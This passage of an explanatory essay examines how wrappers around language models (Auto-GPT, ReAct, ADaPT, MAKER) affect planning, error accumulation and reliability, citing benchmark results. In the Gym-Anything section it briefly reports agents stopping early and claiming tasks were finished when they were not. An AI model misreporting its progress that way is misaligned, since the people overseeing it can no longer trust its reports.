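The frontier is now empty, so the search ends. F is in the visited set, so the answer is yes, after 14 calls. Without the link D→F, the search would end after round 3 and the answer would be no. The visited set also stops the wrapper from following D→A back to the start and looping. This standard algorithm, called breadth-first search, takes at most N² calls for a network of N points (36 here), and the wrapper needs only a few bits of memory per point.

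Now suppose that a model has to read the whole network and answer without a wrapper. Gai and colleagues prove that no transformer can do this correctly for every network, under three assumptions:

1. The number of layers stays fixed as networks grow, the model's size grows no faster than a fixed power of the input length, and its numerical precision has the usual limits.
2. Any chain of thought is short, at most a constant times the logarithm of the input length.
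3. NL is not contained in TC⁰.

TC⁰ is the class of problems that circuits can solve with a fixed number of layers and a polynomial number of gates. It includes every problem that a transformer meeting the first assumption can solve. NL is the class of problems that a machine can solve with very little memory if it is allowed to guess. Route-finding is one of the hardest problems in NL, in the sense that very simple circuits can turn any other NL problem into a route-finding problem. If such a transformer could always find the route, every problem in NL would therefore also be in TC⁰. Most complexity theorists believe this is impossible, but no one has proved it.

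A short chain of thought doesn't help because there are so few possible short chains. If the model writes 20 tokens and each can be one of two symbols, there are about a million chains. A circuit with two more layers can check all of them in parallel.

The assumption about short chains severely limits what the theorem implies for current models. For an input of a million symbols, the logarithm of the length is about 20, while models that reason at length write many thousands of tokens. Merrill and Sabharwal showed that a chain of about n² steps would solve the problem without any wrapper. The theorem also requires a correct answer on every network, however large, so a model could fail by this standard and still be right about most networks that people care about.

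Looking up a link is so easy that ordinary code could do it and then find the route without a model. Schuurmans restricted the outside program to pattern matching to prevent this, but in this example the search program combines all the answers. The theorem shows that a model and wrapper together can compute more than the model alone, and here the extra power comes from the wrapper.

### Training a model to do without its wrapper

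Gai and colleagues also tested whether training can put a wrapper's work into a model's weights. They recorded the runs of the wrapped model, which they call the teacher, as text. They then trained a second model, the student, to write out a whole run by itself and finish with the answer. If a student of the same size matched its teacher, one call would have been enough for the whole procedure.

The first tests used transformers with two layers and about 680,000 parameters. One task was to write strings of 64 brackets in which every bracket closes properly. The other was Sokoban, a puzzle in which a player pushes a box onto a target, played here on a five-by-five grid. One wrapper backtracked when a checker's estimate of the chance of success fell. Another, used only on Sokoban, ran A* search, a standard method for finding short routes, considering only the two moves the model rated most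 likely. This second wrapper solved 99% of puzzles like those in training and 98% of a set that tended to need longer solutions.

No student model of the same size matched the original model with its wrapper. Students trained from scratch did worse than the original model without a wrapper, and those that started from the original model performed about as well as it did without one. Training on twenty times as many recorded runs made almost no difference.

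Larger students did better. With the backtracking wrapper, the largest ones outperformed their teachers on both tasks. With A* search, the gap between student and teacher shrank from 65 points to 13 as the students grew, but no student caught up. A longer chain of thought also worked. On 20-step arithmetic problems, a model that had learned to write out at least 19 steps matched the wrapped version.

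Gai and colleagues also report that a same-size student can learn a simpler wrapper, but the evidence is weaker. Their wrapper for the bracket task deleted the last four tokens whenever a checker flagged an error. With a perfect checker, the wrapped model produced valid strings 99.6% of the time on the familiar mix of brackets and 87.3% on an unfamiliar one. The student that did best on the familiar mix scored 97.0% and 67.7%, not far above the unwrapped model's 94.7% and 65.0%.

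Several of these wrappers also had information that the student lacked. In the arithmetic test, for example, the checker compared each proposed step with the correct one. So the gap between teacher and student can reflect missing information as well as missing computing power.

The test on competition mathematics avoids this problem because its wrapper had no checker. The core model was Qwen3-1.7B, with its built-in long reasoning switched off. The wrapper arranged the calls in a tree. Each call at the bottom wrote a solution, and each call above read a few solutions and wrote a new one, until a single answer remained. Gai and colleagues trained the students only on runs that ended in a correct answer, taken from 1,500 problems, and tested on 500 other problems.

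A single plain call solved about 31% of the test problems. The largest tree, which made 85 calls, solved 43.6%, while student models of the same size trained on the trees reached only about 36%. Students trained on the deepest trees did very badly. Training more of the weights added only about two points, but a student built on the 4-billion-parameter model of the same family outperformed its teacher.

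This fits the theory but doesn't show that computing power is the cause. The 4B model was probably better at mathematics before it saw any of the recorded runs. The gain of about 13 points is also measured against one call, not a majority vote among 85 independent answers, so it doesn't show an improvement for the same amount of compute.

Small trees of calls helped a stronger model less. QED-Nano, a 4B model trained to write olympiad proofs, uses about 40,000 tokens per call. On 300 problems, trees of five to seven calls did not clearly improve on a single call, but a tree of 40 calls did. This is consistent with the theory, under which small trees should add less when each call already contains a long chain of thought, but the result comes from a single run with one model.

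### Knowledge, reliable steps and a procedure

More computation can't replace missing knowledge. If the model has no way of finding out whether C links to D, no order of queries will reveal it. The route-finding proof also assumes that every call is correct, and one wrong "no" about C→D in round 2 would end the search with the wrong answer.

A larger model or a longer chain of thought can provide the same computing power as a wrapper, so the case for a wrapper depends on the core model. It is strongest when the model answers briefly, the problem has many dependent steps, and the model can do each step reliably. GPT-4 often answered briefly in April 2023, but models that reason at length do not.

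A programmer chose breadth-first search knowing that it would work. Auto-GPT had no such procedure for planning a dinner party. Its loop had enough computing power to carry out a good plan, but the model had to produce the plan itself, and it got stuck on the appetisers.

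## Splitting goals and checking progress

Auto-GPT needed executive function to get beyond the first steps of a task. In a wrapper, this means dividing a goal into subtasks, putting them in order, judging when one is complete, noticing repetition, changing a plan that isn't working, and stopping. The wrapper's own code mostly prompts the model for these decisions and acts on the replies, so a job can go wrong because of the prompt, the model's judgement or a faulty tool.

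### Six jobs in one set of tests

Kinniment, Sato and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks*, recorded failures at all six. They worked at METR (formerly ARC Evals), a group that tests models for dangerous abilities. They built four agents from GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude and gave each one 12 tasks, from finding a password on a computer to fine-tuning a language model. Like Auto-GPT, the agents ran in a ReAct-style loop of reasoning, actions and results. Three of the agents could also delegate subtasks to fresh copies of the model.

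| Job | How the wrapper handles it | A failure in the tests |
|---|---|---|
| Dividing the goal | The model writes "Delegate" and a subtask, which a fresh copy attempts | The subtask left out which university a person attended, so the copy researched a namesake |
| Ordering subtasks | The model picks each action from the history in its prompt | An agent tried to use a program before it had finished writing it |
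| Judging completion | The model writes "Return" and its result | An agent returned the first articles on a BBC page instead of the most-read ones |
| Noticing repetition | The program adds occasional advice to the prompt, and a person ends runs that are stuck | An agent kept clicking the wrong part of a web-hosting site |
| Replanning | The model can write new reasoning after each result | An agent trying to make a phone call wrongly decided that its login details were invalid |
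| Stopping | The model writes "Return", or a person ends the run | Another agent made one guess at where those login details were, then stopped looking |

Of the 48 runs, nine succeeded completely and three partially. The published descriptions mention a loop or a repeated mistake in 11 of the 39 runs that did not fully succeed. Other agents gave up too early. One was looking for the number of valid votes in Austria's 2022 presidential election, didn't scroll far enough down the page, and decided to wait until the results were out.

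A good stopping rule is hard to write because some runs loop and others end too early. Code can count repeated actions and end the run, which saves money but doesn't complete the task. Herd suggests prompting the model to consider whether the recent past seems repetitive. That might detect a loop, but the model still has to think of something else to try. A rule against giving up would turn some of the early exits into loops.

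Kinniment and colleagues ran the models at temperature 0, which may have made loops more likely. At that setting the software always picks the most probable token, so a prompt that has barely changed tends to produce the same action again. They thought small changes to the temperature, fine-tuning or wrapper might affect the loops, and they did not expect looping to decrease predictably as models got larger.

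The wrapper's instructions warned the model that when it delegated a task, the new copy would not see its parent's earlier actions, so the parent should pass on critical information. The agents still left out things like account passwords.

Two of the agents used the same version of GPT-4, which allows a rough test of the wrapper. One had a bare loop with shell commands, and the other added delegation and a web browser. The results table identifies the agents only by number, but the accounts of individual runs make it fairly clear which is which. The bare loop completed two of 12 tasks, and the fuller wrapper completed four. Both extra tasks involved reading a web page, and the developers had used one of them while building the browser, so the browser probably explains the gain better than delegation does. A pre-release GPT-4 in nearly the same wrapper, with a shorter context window, completed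 only one task. With only 12 tasks per agent, any of these differences could be luck.

### Auto-GPT's scores

*GAIA* (Mialon, Fourrier and colleagues, 2023) compared Auto-GPT with the language model it runs on. GAIA is a set of 466 questions that are simple for people but take several steps, such as looking up the enrolment of a particular clinical trial. Level 1 questions need at most about five steps, Level 2 roughly five to ten, and Level 3 any number. One member of the team worked at the company behind Auto-GPT, so the team was unlikely to be hostile to it.

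| System | Level 1 | Level 2 | Average time at Level 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 alone | 9.1% | 2.6% | 11 seconds |
| GPT-4 in Auto-GPT | 14.4% | 0.4% | 7.6 minutes |
| GPT-4 with hand-picked plugins | 30.3% | 9.7% | 39 seconds |
| People | 93.9% | 91.8% | 6.8 minutes |

None of the three AI systems answered a Level 3 question correctly. Across the whole benchmark, Auto-GPT got about 22 questions right, GPT-4 alone about 20, and GPT-4 with plugins about 68. (The paper's text calls Auto-GPT disappointing even at Level 1 compared with GPT-4 alone, but its table puts Auto-GPT ahead there.)

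Auto-GPT did slightly better than GPT-4 alone on the shortest questions. On Level 2, where planning and checking ought to matter more, it answered one of 245 questions correctly, while GPT-4 alone answered about six. This is a bad result for the self-prompting loop, because Auto-GPT could use tools such as web search and GPT-4 had none.

In a different setting, with plugins, GPT-4 could do some replanning after a bad start. One question asked for the colour of the object under which James Bond hides at the end of *Goldfinger*. The model searched for the colour of the "object" in the ending scene, read a page, searched again for the colour of the "parachute", and found the answer. The comparison is limited because a person chose the plugins for each question, which is part of executive function. Kinniment and colleagues also note that the GPT-4 versions that supported plugins were different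 from the ones they tested. Mialon and colleagues suspected that Auto-GPT's prompts and settings were to blame for its scores, but did not test this.

*Auto-GPT for Online Decision Making* (Yang, Yue and He, June 2023) tested different models in the same wrapper, a version of Auto-GPT adapted to two simulated environments. In WebShop, the agent has to buy a product that matches a description, and in ALFWorld it does household chores in a text game. At every step, the wrapper prompted the model to fill in fields for its thoughts, reasoning, plan and criticism before choosing an action.

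| Core model in Auto-GPT | WebShop purchases correct (of 50) | ALFWorld games won (of 134) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 12 | 65 |
| Claude | 7 | 11 |
| GPT-3.5 | 6 | 10 |
| Vicuna | 0 | 0 |

Vicuna, an open model, failed on WebShop because it could not produce replies in the required format. GPT-4, given only a few examples of how to use the tools, beat a much smaller model that had learned ALFWorld from demonstrations and won about 41 games. The experiment didn't test GPT-4 in a plainer loop, so it doesn't show how much Auto-GPT's planning fields contributed. Including a field also doesn't guarantee that the model will use it to think, and in one published WebShop reply the criticism field contains only "N/A".

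The weaker models were bad at judging whether they had finished a task. GPT-3.5 ended 87% of its ALFWorld games, but it had reached the goal in only about 8% of those. Yang and colleagues also tried adding suggestions from the specialist model, which often repeated the same move many times. GPT-3.5 followed these suggestions and got stuck in loops, and its wins fell from ten to four. GPT-4 ignored most of them and won 69 games instead of 65.

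*AutoGen* (2023), which presents a competing framework, reports that it was difficult to get Auto-GPT to follow the instructions for a set of browser tasks. This fits the complaints from Auto-GPT's first users, who had to watch for loops and distraction while the charges added up.

### Splitting a task only when it fails

BabyAGI and Auto-GPT split a goal before the model had found out which parts were difficult. ReAct lets the model plan as it goes. Its prompt contains one or more worked examples that alternate reasoning with actions and their results. In a household game, a line of reasoning might divide the goal ("find a mug, clean it, then put it on the desk"), record that a subgoal is complete, or suggest where to look next.

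Yao, Zhao and colleagues (2022), who introduced the method in *ReAct*, tested it with parts removed, using Google's PaLM 540B as the core model. With the best of six prompts for each version, the full method won 71% of ALFWorld games, and a version without the written reasoning won 45%. A third version, which won 53%, could write only about the current state and what remained to be done. It could not divide the goal into subgoals or decide whether a subgoal was complete.

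That is some of the best early evidence for executive function, because the model and the available actions stayed the same. But the advantage over the restricted version shrinks from 18 points to 9 when scores are averaged over the six prompts. ReAct also had trouble with loops well before Auto-GPT existed. On HotpotQA, PaLM often repeated its earlier thoughts and actions, and Yao and colleagues suspected that always choosing the most probable token was part of the cause.

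Prasad, Koller and colleagues (2023) added a rule for when to split, in *ADaPT*. It works like this:

1. A ReAct-style executor attempts the whole task and reports whether it succeeded.
2. If it reports failure, another call writes a short plan. The steps are joined by "and" if all of them are necessary, or by "or" if they are alternatives.
3. Each step goes back to the executor as a task of its own.
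4. If a step fails, the wrapper splits it again, up to a fixed depth.

Suppose the task is to put a clean mug on the desk and the executor can't find a mug. The plan might be to find a mug, clean it and put it on the desk. If the executor still can't find one, that step could be split into searching the cupboards or the worktop, while the easy steps stay whole.

With GPT-3.5 as the core model, ADaPT won 71.6% of ALFWorld games, compared with 43.3% for both ReAct and a method that wrote a full plan in advance. Allowing deeper splitting also raised the success rate. Part of the gain may come from extra attempts, since ADaPT keeps working after ReAct would have stopped. Reflexion, which also gets repeated attempts, finished about 14 points behind ADaPT, so retrying probably doesn't explain the whole gain. ADaPT splits a task only when the executor reports failure, so it never splits a task that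 the executor wrongly reports as complete.

### Subtasks that need the whole context

Splitting works best when each part can be solved from a short description. In the route-finding example, the prompt to check for a link from C to D doesn't need to include the reason for the check. Research on a person may need more detail, because the name alone may not identify them. The agent that looked up a namesake could have done useful research if the message to it had included the university.

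Ought, a research non-profit, studied this problem with people before wrappers became popular. It used the term factored cognition for solving a large problem through many small tasks, each done by someone who sees only a little of the whole. In *Evaluating Arguments One Step at a Time* (2020), Ought divided arguments about film reviews into steps and had participants judge single steps without reading everything else. Participants could expose some false claims by spotting an implausible step, but they often disagreed about whether a step was valid. Ought concluded that the method was brittle even for arguments with only a few steps.

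The participants were people, so a weak language model can't explain the difficulty. The result is still only modest evidence about wrappers, because judging an argument is harder to divide than many practical jobs, and Ought suggested that better instructions or longer arguments with more evidence might have helped.

Many later wrappers separate planning from action. In *Reason-Plan-ReAct* (2025), for example, one agent plans and supervises while others operate the tools, on the theory that a single model does both jobs worse when its context fills up with details. This keeps the planner's prompt short, but executors may lack information they need if the planner leaves it out.

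### Expert plans in office software

*EnterpriseOps-Gym* (Malay, Nayak and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 recent models on this kind of work, using 1,150 tasks in simulated office systems. An expert needs nine steps on average and 34 for the longest task. Claude Opus 4.5 had the highest score, 37.4%.

In one task, the agent had to attach the right help article to a customer's case and email the customer a solution. The agent found the article but labelled it "resolution", although the instructions required the label "suggested" for articles found by automated search. It also failed to send the email because the case record didn't contain the address. It could have found the address by following the contact number in the case to another record and then to a list of users.

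In *EnterpriseOps-Gym*, adding irrelevant tools made almost no difference to the models' scores. Plans written by human experts raised the scores by 14 to 35 percentage points, which suggests that the models could carry out many more tasks than they could plan. The experiments made the other parts of the tasks easier by assuming perfect retrieval of the right tools and background knowledge, according to a summary of the paper for the ICML conference.

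The gain from these plans is larger than a wrapper is likely to get by prompting for a plan, because the wrapper's plan has to come from the same model that misread the rule. The experts wrote each plan alongside a complete solution they had carried out by hand, and the plan explained which rules applied and why the steps came in that order. In the help-article task, such a plan would give the correct label and explain how to get to the email address. The experiment therefore measures the combined value of good planning and a good deal of information about the answer.

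More elaborate agent arrangements did not close the gap. Dividing a task into subtasks sometimes lowered the score because later steps depended on changes that earlier steps made to the database. Thirty of the tasks were impossible or against the rules, and the best model refused these without side effects only 53.9% of the time.

Newer models do better. Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that runs its own benchmark tests, repeated the evaluation in July. Claude Fable 5 passed 51% of tasks, the most of any model tested. It passed 79% of the individual checks, but missing one requirement is often enough to fail a task. On the company's updated leaderboard, Claude Fable 5 scores 51.1%, and two of Google's smaller Gemini Flash models are about a point behind.

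### Agents that stop too soon

Agents still have trouble judging when a long task is complete. *Gym-Anything* (Aggarwal, Neubig and Welleck, 2026) introduces a benchmark of 200 tasks, each in a different piece of software, that often take a person more than 200 steps. The best model completed 27.5% of them, partly because the tasks were designed to target known weaknesses of earlier agents. Agents also often stopped after a few dozen steps, and some claimed to have finished when they hadn't.

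Aggarwal and colleagues added an auditor, a separate model call that runs whenever the agent signals that it has finished. The auditor checks all the screenshots to decide whether the task is complete and, if not, reports what is missing to the agent. Its input leaves out the agent's reasoning, which had biased its judgement. With the auditor, Gemini-3-Flash completed 28 of 200 tasks (14.0%), up from 23 (11.5%). This gain is small and could be due to chance. Some of it may also come from extra steps, since the audited agent could keep working after wrongly signalling that it had finished.

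The same problem appeared while Aggarwal and colleagues were building the benchmark. They had Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 install and set up each program, and the agents often stopped with placeholder data or the wrong screen showing. The team suspected that the models lost track of the requirements after hundreds of thousands of tokens, so they had the wrapper prompt any agent that stopped to reread the guidelines and checklists and complete whatever it had skipped. This is close to Herd's idea of pasting the goal back into the prompt. They report that the added prompt fixed many omissions, but give no figure for its effect alone.

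### The loop, the model or the tools

The clearest difference in the 2023 results came from the underlying model. Replacing GPT-3.5 with GPT-4 in Auto-GPT raised its ALFWorld wins from 10 to 65, with no improvement to the loop. Better tools probably explain why METR's fuller GPT-4 agent beat the bare one.

Auto-GPT's loop also contributed to its failure, which therefore can't be attributed to GPT-4 alone. On GAIA's Level 2 questions, GPT-4 did worse inside the loop than on its own, even though the loop gave it web access. ReAct and ADaPT were better designed, and both improved performance without changing the model. ReAct prompted the model to track subgoals, and ADaPT prompted it to split only the steps that failed.

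Models in wrappers have since scored much higher on GAIA. Kapoor and colleagues ran GPT-4.1, a model from April 2025, on the benchmark's 165 public questions, and it scored 49.7% in one wrapper and 50.3% in another. The questions, tools and wrappers had all changed since the Auto-GPT test, so we can't tell how much each change contributed to the rise. But two separately built wrappers got almost the same result from one model, which is closer to what the objector expected than to what Herd expected.

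Herd was right that a chat user supplies something the model lacks, as the expert plans in EnterpriseOps-Gym confirm. His proposed fixes mostly prompt the model to supply it instead. This works when the model can make the judgement but wouldn't do so unprompted, as with skipped checklist items. It doesn't help when an agent has misread a rule and doesn't detect the error in its plan.

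## How errors accumulate over many steps

An agent has many chances to go wrong on a long job, even when its plan is good. If each of n steps succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, and nothing repairs a mistake, the whole job succeeds with probability pⁿ. At 99% per step, the chance of success is 90% for ten steps, 37% for 100 and about one in 23,000 for 1,000.

Under the same formula, small improvements in per-step accuracy, p, are valuable. A job has a 50% chance of success when it is ln(0.5)/ln(p) steps long, which is 69 steps at 99% accuracy and 693 at 99.9%. A wrapper that repaired nine mistakes in ten would therefore let the same model complete jobs about ten times as long with the same chance of success.

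### LeCun's argument

In March 2023, a month before Herd's posts, Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, used this arithmetic against language models in general. PPC Land's *lecun calls auto regressive llms doomed at nyu seminar* reports his slide. If each token has probability e of taking the answer outside the set of correct answers, an answer of n tokens is correct with probability (1 − e)ⁿ. Better training can lower e, but that only slows the decline as n grows. LeCun concluded that the problem is generating text one token at a time.

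The slide states that errors are independent. The argument holds only if they are also permanent, and critics attack this second assumption. Sawtell-Rickson (2025), in *Autoregressive Errors are Independent?*, recounts an interview in which LeCun granted that independence is a strong assumption, and the interviewer asked whether a model might correct itself as it goes. *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument* (2026) accepts the algebra and treats both assumptions as claims to test on real systems.

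Models that reason at length don't seem to fit LeCun's formula, which assumes that errors are never repaired. Under that assumption, for a 40,000-token chain of thought to end in the right answer half the time, only about one token in 58,000 could be a fatal mistake. More likely, many bad tokens do no lasting harm because the model can write that a result looks wrong and work it out again. The formula better describes a wrapper like BabyAGI, which stores the model's output without checking it.

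### Half-lives

Steps are hard to count in real work, so Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, measured a task by how long it takes a person. In his model, an agent has the same chance of failing in each minute of that time (a constant hazard rate). Each agent then has a half-life, h, and completes a task of length t with probability 0.5^(t/h). An agent with a half-life of one hour would succeed on 50% of one-hour tasks and 25% of two-hour tasks.

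Ord used METR's results on 170 tasks, mostly in software, cybersecurity and machine learning. METR had fitted a curve with two adjustable numbers to each agent's results. Ord's curve has only one and appeared to fit about as well overall, better for some agents and worse for others, though he ran no formal comparison. It predicts that the task length at which an agent succeeds 80% of the time is 0.32 times the length at which it succeeds 50% of the time. METR's estimates of these lengths for Claude 3.7 Sonnet were 15 and 59 minutes, a ratio of 0.25, which Ord considered within the margin of error.

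People did better on long tasks than a constant failure rate would predict. They succeeded about half the time on tasks of an hour and a half. At a constant failure rate, they would have succeeded on 0.4% of 12-hour tasks, but they succeeded on more than 20%. (Ord's paper gives the predicted figure for 12 hours as 6%, which is the correct figure for six hours.) Ord suggested that people may be better at correcting earlier mistakes. He also noted that pooling people of different ability would produce the same pattern.

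In February 2026, Ord dropped the assumption of a constant failure rate in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*. Gus Hamilton had fitted a more flexible curve, the Weibull, in which the risk of failure falls over the task if a parameter k is below 1, stays constant if k is 1, and rises if k is above 1. He estimated k at about 0.6 for models and 0.37 for people. METR's original curve fitted slightly better still, and the two curves differ by a factor of 20 in how long a task an agent can complete with 99% reliability.

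Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, argues that such curves can't show a falling risk. Suppose that half the tasks are easy and half are hard, and each kind has its own constant failure rate. Agents fail most of the long hard tasks, so nearly all the long successes are on easy ones, and the pooled curve flattens as if the risk had fallen. Running each task more than once can help to distinguish a falling risk from differences between tasks. An agent that always solves half the tasks and never solves the rest will succeed on both of two runs 50% of the time, while an agent with a 50% chance on every task will do so 25% of the time. Larger differences between tasks explain more of the flattening.

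In METR's repeated runs, Zhao found no sign of a falling risk of failure for any model. For the five strongest models in the earlier of two data releases, the results suggested a rising risk. That finding depends on assumptions that can't be tested with the data, including that runs are independent. In the later release, none of the ten strongest models showed a clear rise on the tasks that METR had timed people doing. A rise could also mean that long tasks are harder for agents than the human times suggest. The half-life remains a reasonable rule of thumb near the 50% mark, but it is weak evidence about how agents fail.

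### Mistakes that cause more mistakes

Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, studied the failures using a task that requires no planning. The prompt contains a dictionary that gives each of many five-letter words a whole number between −99 and 99. On each turn the model receives a word, adds its number to a running total and replies with the new total. If the first two words are "apple" (12) and "river" (−7), the correct replies are 12 and 5. Each word determines the next step and the dictionary supplies all the knowledge needed, so any failure is a failure of execution.

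Most of the models, which had between 4 and 32 billion parameters, were nearly perfect on the first turn. But by turn 15, even the best of them, Qwen3-32B, had less than a 50% chance of having made no errors. At a constant 99% accuracy per turn, that chance would not have dropped to 50% until about turn 69, so the models were becoming less accurate as they went on.

Accuracy could fall over many steps because the context grows longer or because it contains the model's earlier mistakes. To separate the two, Sinha and colleagues rewrote the chat history so that a chosen share of the earlier answers was wrong, then measured accuracy at turn 100. With a perfect history, small models were still somewhat less accurate than at the start, while models with more than 200 billion parameters were nearly perfect. In both groups, accuracy fell as the share of wrong answers in the history rose. Sinha and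 colleagues call this effect self-conditioning. A model trained to continue text plausibly tends to make more mistakes when the text already contains many.

Reasoning models didn't have the problem. At turn 100, Qwen3 models with thinking switched on were as accurate after a history of wrong answers as after a history of correct ones. This may be because reinforcement learning trains a model to get the answer right instead of continuing the pattern. It may also be because the software removes earlier reasoning from the context, so the model works on each turn afresh.

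Some remedies need only a change to the wrapper. Keeping only the most recent turns in the prompt made the other models last much longer, although this works only when the latest total contains everything the model needs. Prompting models to recheck their totals worked less well. It helped the Gemma3 models at first, but the extra text soon filled their context windows, and the Qwen3 reasoning models made mistakes while rechecking. Most of Herd's suggested fixes were rechecking prompts like these.

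The difficulty of each step also matters. *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (2026) reports that Qwen3 models of the same sizes could keep a counter where they had failed to keep a running total. The counter only went up by one at a time, and the model wrote it out at every step.

Self-conditioning probably contributes to the loops agents get stuck in. Sinha and colleagues read records of failed runs and judged that about 20% of the failures on GAIA, 33% on WebShop and 48% on ALFWorld resembled self-conditioning. They acknowledge that such judgements are subjective.

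Reasoning also let models do far more in one reply. When given many words at once and made to answer immediately, DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2 could not reliably add more than six numbers. GPT-5, which reasons first, added 2,176 with at least 80% accuracy, and Claude 4 Sonnet added 432. Assuming GPT-5 corrected none of its mistakes along the way, it made about one per 10,000 steps.

Newer models still get worse as tasks get longer, but a wrapper can slow the decline. In *ExeWorldBench* (2026), models write code that simulates a chain of physical events in a 3D scene. On one of its tasks, GPT-6 Astra's score on 13-step chains was about a fifth of its score on short ones. The same model's score stayed comparatively stable inside Codex CLI, OpenAI's coding wrapper. Claude Fable 5.1 also declined more gradually inside Claude Code than alone. Coding wrappers let a model run its program and fix what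 breaks, which is a likely cause of the difference, although extra computation might explain some of it.

### Voting at every step

A wrapper can also repair mistakes without detecting them, by making each step three times and taking the majority answer. With independent votes that are each right 99% of the time, at least two are right with probability

0.99³ + 3 × 0.99² × 0.01 = 0.9997

Over 100 steps, this raises the chance of success from 37% to 97%. It also triples the computation, so the fair comparison is with three attempts at the whole job. In the table, a perfect checker picks out a correct attempt if any of the three is correct.

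| Steps | One attempt | Three whole attempts and a perfect checker | Majority of three at each step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 90.4% | 99.9% | 99.7% |
| 100 | 36.6% | 74.5% | 97.1% |
| 1,000 | 0.004% | 0.01% | 74.2% |

Retrying a whole task several times and choosing a correct attempt works as well as voting on each step when the task is short, but it is almost useless when the task is long, because every attempt contains a mistake somewhere. Voting on each step can therefore complete long tasks that the same number of model calls can't complete through plain retries.

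### A million moves without a mistake

Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025) applied voting to the Towers of Hanoi in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*. In this puzzle, a player moves a stack of disks, one at a time, from one peg to another, using a third peg and never putting a larger disk on a smaller one. Solving it with 20 disks takes at least 2²⁰ − 1 = 1,048,575 moves. In earlier tests, leading models that wrote out a whole solution failed beyond about six disks, or 63 moves.

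Their wrapper, MAKER, gives every move its own set of model calls:

1. The wrapper writes a prompt containing the rules, a strategy, the previous move and the current position. It leaves out the rest of the history.
2. It sends this prompt to the model at least three times. Each reply contains some reasoning, the next move and the position after it.
3. It throws away any reply that is in the wrong format or reaches 750 tokens.
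4. It counts identical answers and keeps making calls until one answer is three votes ahead of every other.
5. It puts the winning position into the prompt for the next move.

Suppose that the right answer has probability p and competes with a single wrong one. If the wrapper requires a lead of k votes, the right answer wins with probability

pᵏ / (pᵏ + (1 − p)ᵏ)

The core model, GPT-4.1-mini, made roughly one mistake per 1,000 moves when its replies were short. At that rate, requiring a lead of two votes would give a 35% chance of finishing all million moves correctly, and a lead of three would give 99.9%. Each extra vote in the required lead cuts the error rate about a thousandfold, so a lead of four would be enough for a billion moves. The required lead grows with the logarithm of the number of steps, s, and total cost grows in proportion to s × ln s.

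This voting method works only if the subtasks are tiny. Replies count as the same vote only if all their moves match, and a model rarely gets every move right in a long sequence. At 99% accuracy per move, Meyerson and colleagues' formula implies that giving each call 100 moves instead of one makes the job about 2.7 times as expensive, and 1,000 moves makes it about 23,000 times as expensive.

MAKER completed the puzzle without an error, using a small model that doesn't reason at length. Retrying the whole puzzle would not have worked, because at one mistake per 1,000 moves, an attempt without error correction has about a 1 in 10⁴⁵⁶ chance of success.

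Throwing away bad replies mattered because the model's mistakes were not fully independent. About one in ten replies longer than 700 tokens was wrong, usually because the reasoning had become confused and circular. Such replies were too rare to change the average much, but they made it more likely that the first two votes on a move would both be wrong. These double errors became more frequent when the wrapper tried to repair badly formatted answers instead of rejecting them.

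One move needed 18 votes. The third peg held a stack with disk 14 at the bottom and disk 2 on top, but some replies wrongly identified disk 14 as the top disk and moved disk 13 onto it, which would have been legal if disk 14 had been on top. The correct move eventually won the vote, but nobody knows why this position was so much harder than the others.

### Tasks without a known procedure

The prompt gave the model a complete strategy: move the smallest disk one peg clockwise, make the only legal move that doesn't involve it, and repeat. A few lines of ordinary code could follow that rule perfectly. Meyerson and colleagues chose the puzzle to test execution alone, and they describe how to divide a task well as an open problem. MAKER therefore provides little evidence about whether a wrapper can plan, and planning was the harder part of the office tasks in EnterpriseOps-Gym.

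In a small test, GPT-4.1-mini divided long multiplication problems itself, voting on how to split each problem as well as on the answers. With enough votes, the system solved every problem with five-digit numbers and about 95% of those with six-digit numbers, well above what a single call achieved. The result is encouraging, but multiplication has a standard method that the model has surely seen many times in training. Each problem also has one right answer, so identical replies are easy to count, whereas two good paragraphs of a report will almost never match word for word.

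Voting also requires the right answer to be the most common one at every step. If the model is right only 40% of the time on some step, requiring a lead of three votes lowers the accuracy on that step to 23%. A single step like this makes a thousand-step job likely to fail.

Sinha and colleagues had much less success with voting. They used Gemma3 12B without written reasoning and gave the votes the same total number of tokens as a chain of thought. The majority vote did only slightly better than a single answer and far worse than the chain of thought. MAKER probably did better because its calls had a clean prompt and room to reason, while Gemma's calls had to answer at once.

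*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) suggests that shared mistakes are common outside puzzles. It reports that when several models got a multiple-choice question wrong, they picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%, although for 98.4% of the questions at least one model had the right answer.

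*Model Capability Dominates* (2026) gives a formula for how much correlated errors weaken voting. If the errors of N votes have an average correlation of ρ, the votes count as only N/(1 + (N − 1)ρ) independent votes. At a correlation of 0.3, eight votes count as 2.6, and no number of votes can count as more than about 3.3. Prompting each voter to use a different strategy did not fix this on competition mathematics. *Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model* (2026) and *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents* (2026) both show mathematically that, in their models of correlated errors, some error remains however many voters take part.

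Independent replications of the million-move run are hard to find. *On the Reliability of Networks of AI Agents* (2026) fits MAKER into a general theory of when networks of agents can correct errors, but it doesn't repeat the experiment, and it describes the match as one of structure, not mechanism. MAKER is strong evidence that a wrapper can make a model reliable at a known procedure, but it remains weak evidence about the open-ended work Herd had in mind until someone gets a similar result on a job with varied steps and no strategy in the prompt.

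## Self-criticism and revision

Majority voting is of little use for proofs, essays and most software. A wrapper can use self-criticism for these instead. Herd's only experimental evidence in April 2023 came from a self-criticism method called Recursive Criticism and Improvement (RCI).

### Three loops from 2023

In the basic loop, a model answers a question, criticizes its answer and revises it in separate calls. *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2023) gives an example. A woman has invited 16 friends to a party and needs 0.75 gift bags per invited guest, because a quarter of them won't come. Each bag costs $2. GPT-3.5 applied the reduction for absent guests twice and answered $18. When prompted to find problems with this answer, it identified the error, and it then revised the answer to $24, which is correct.

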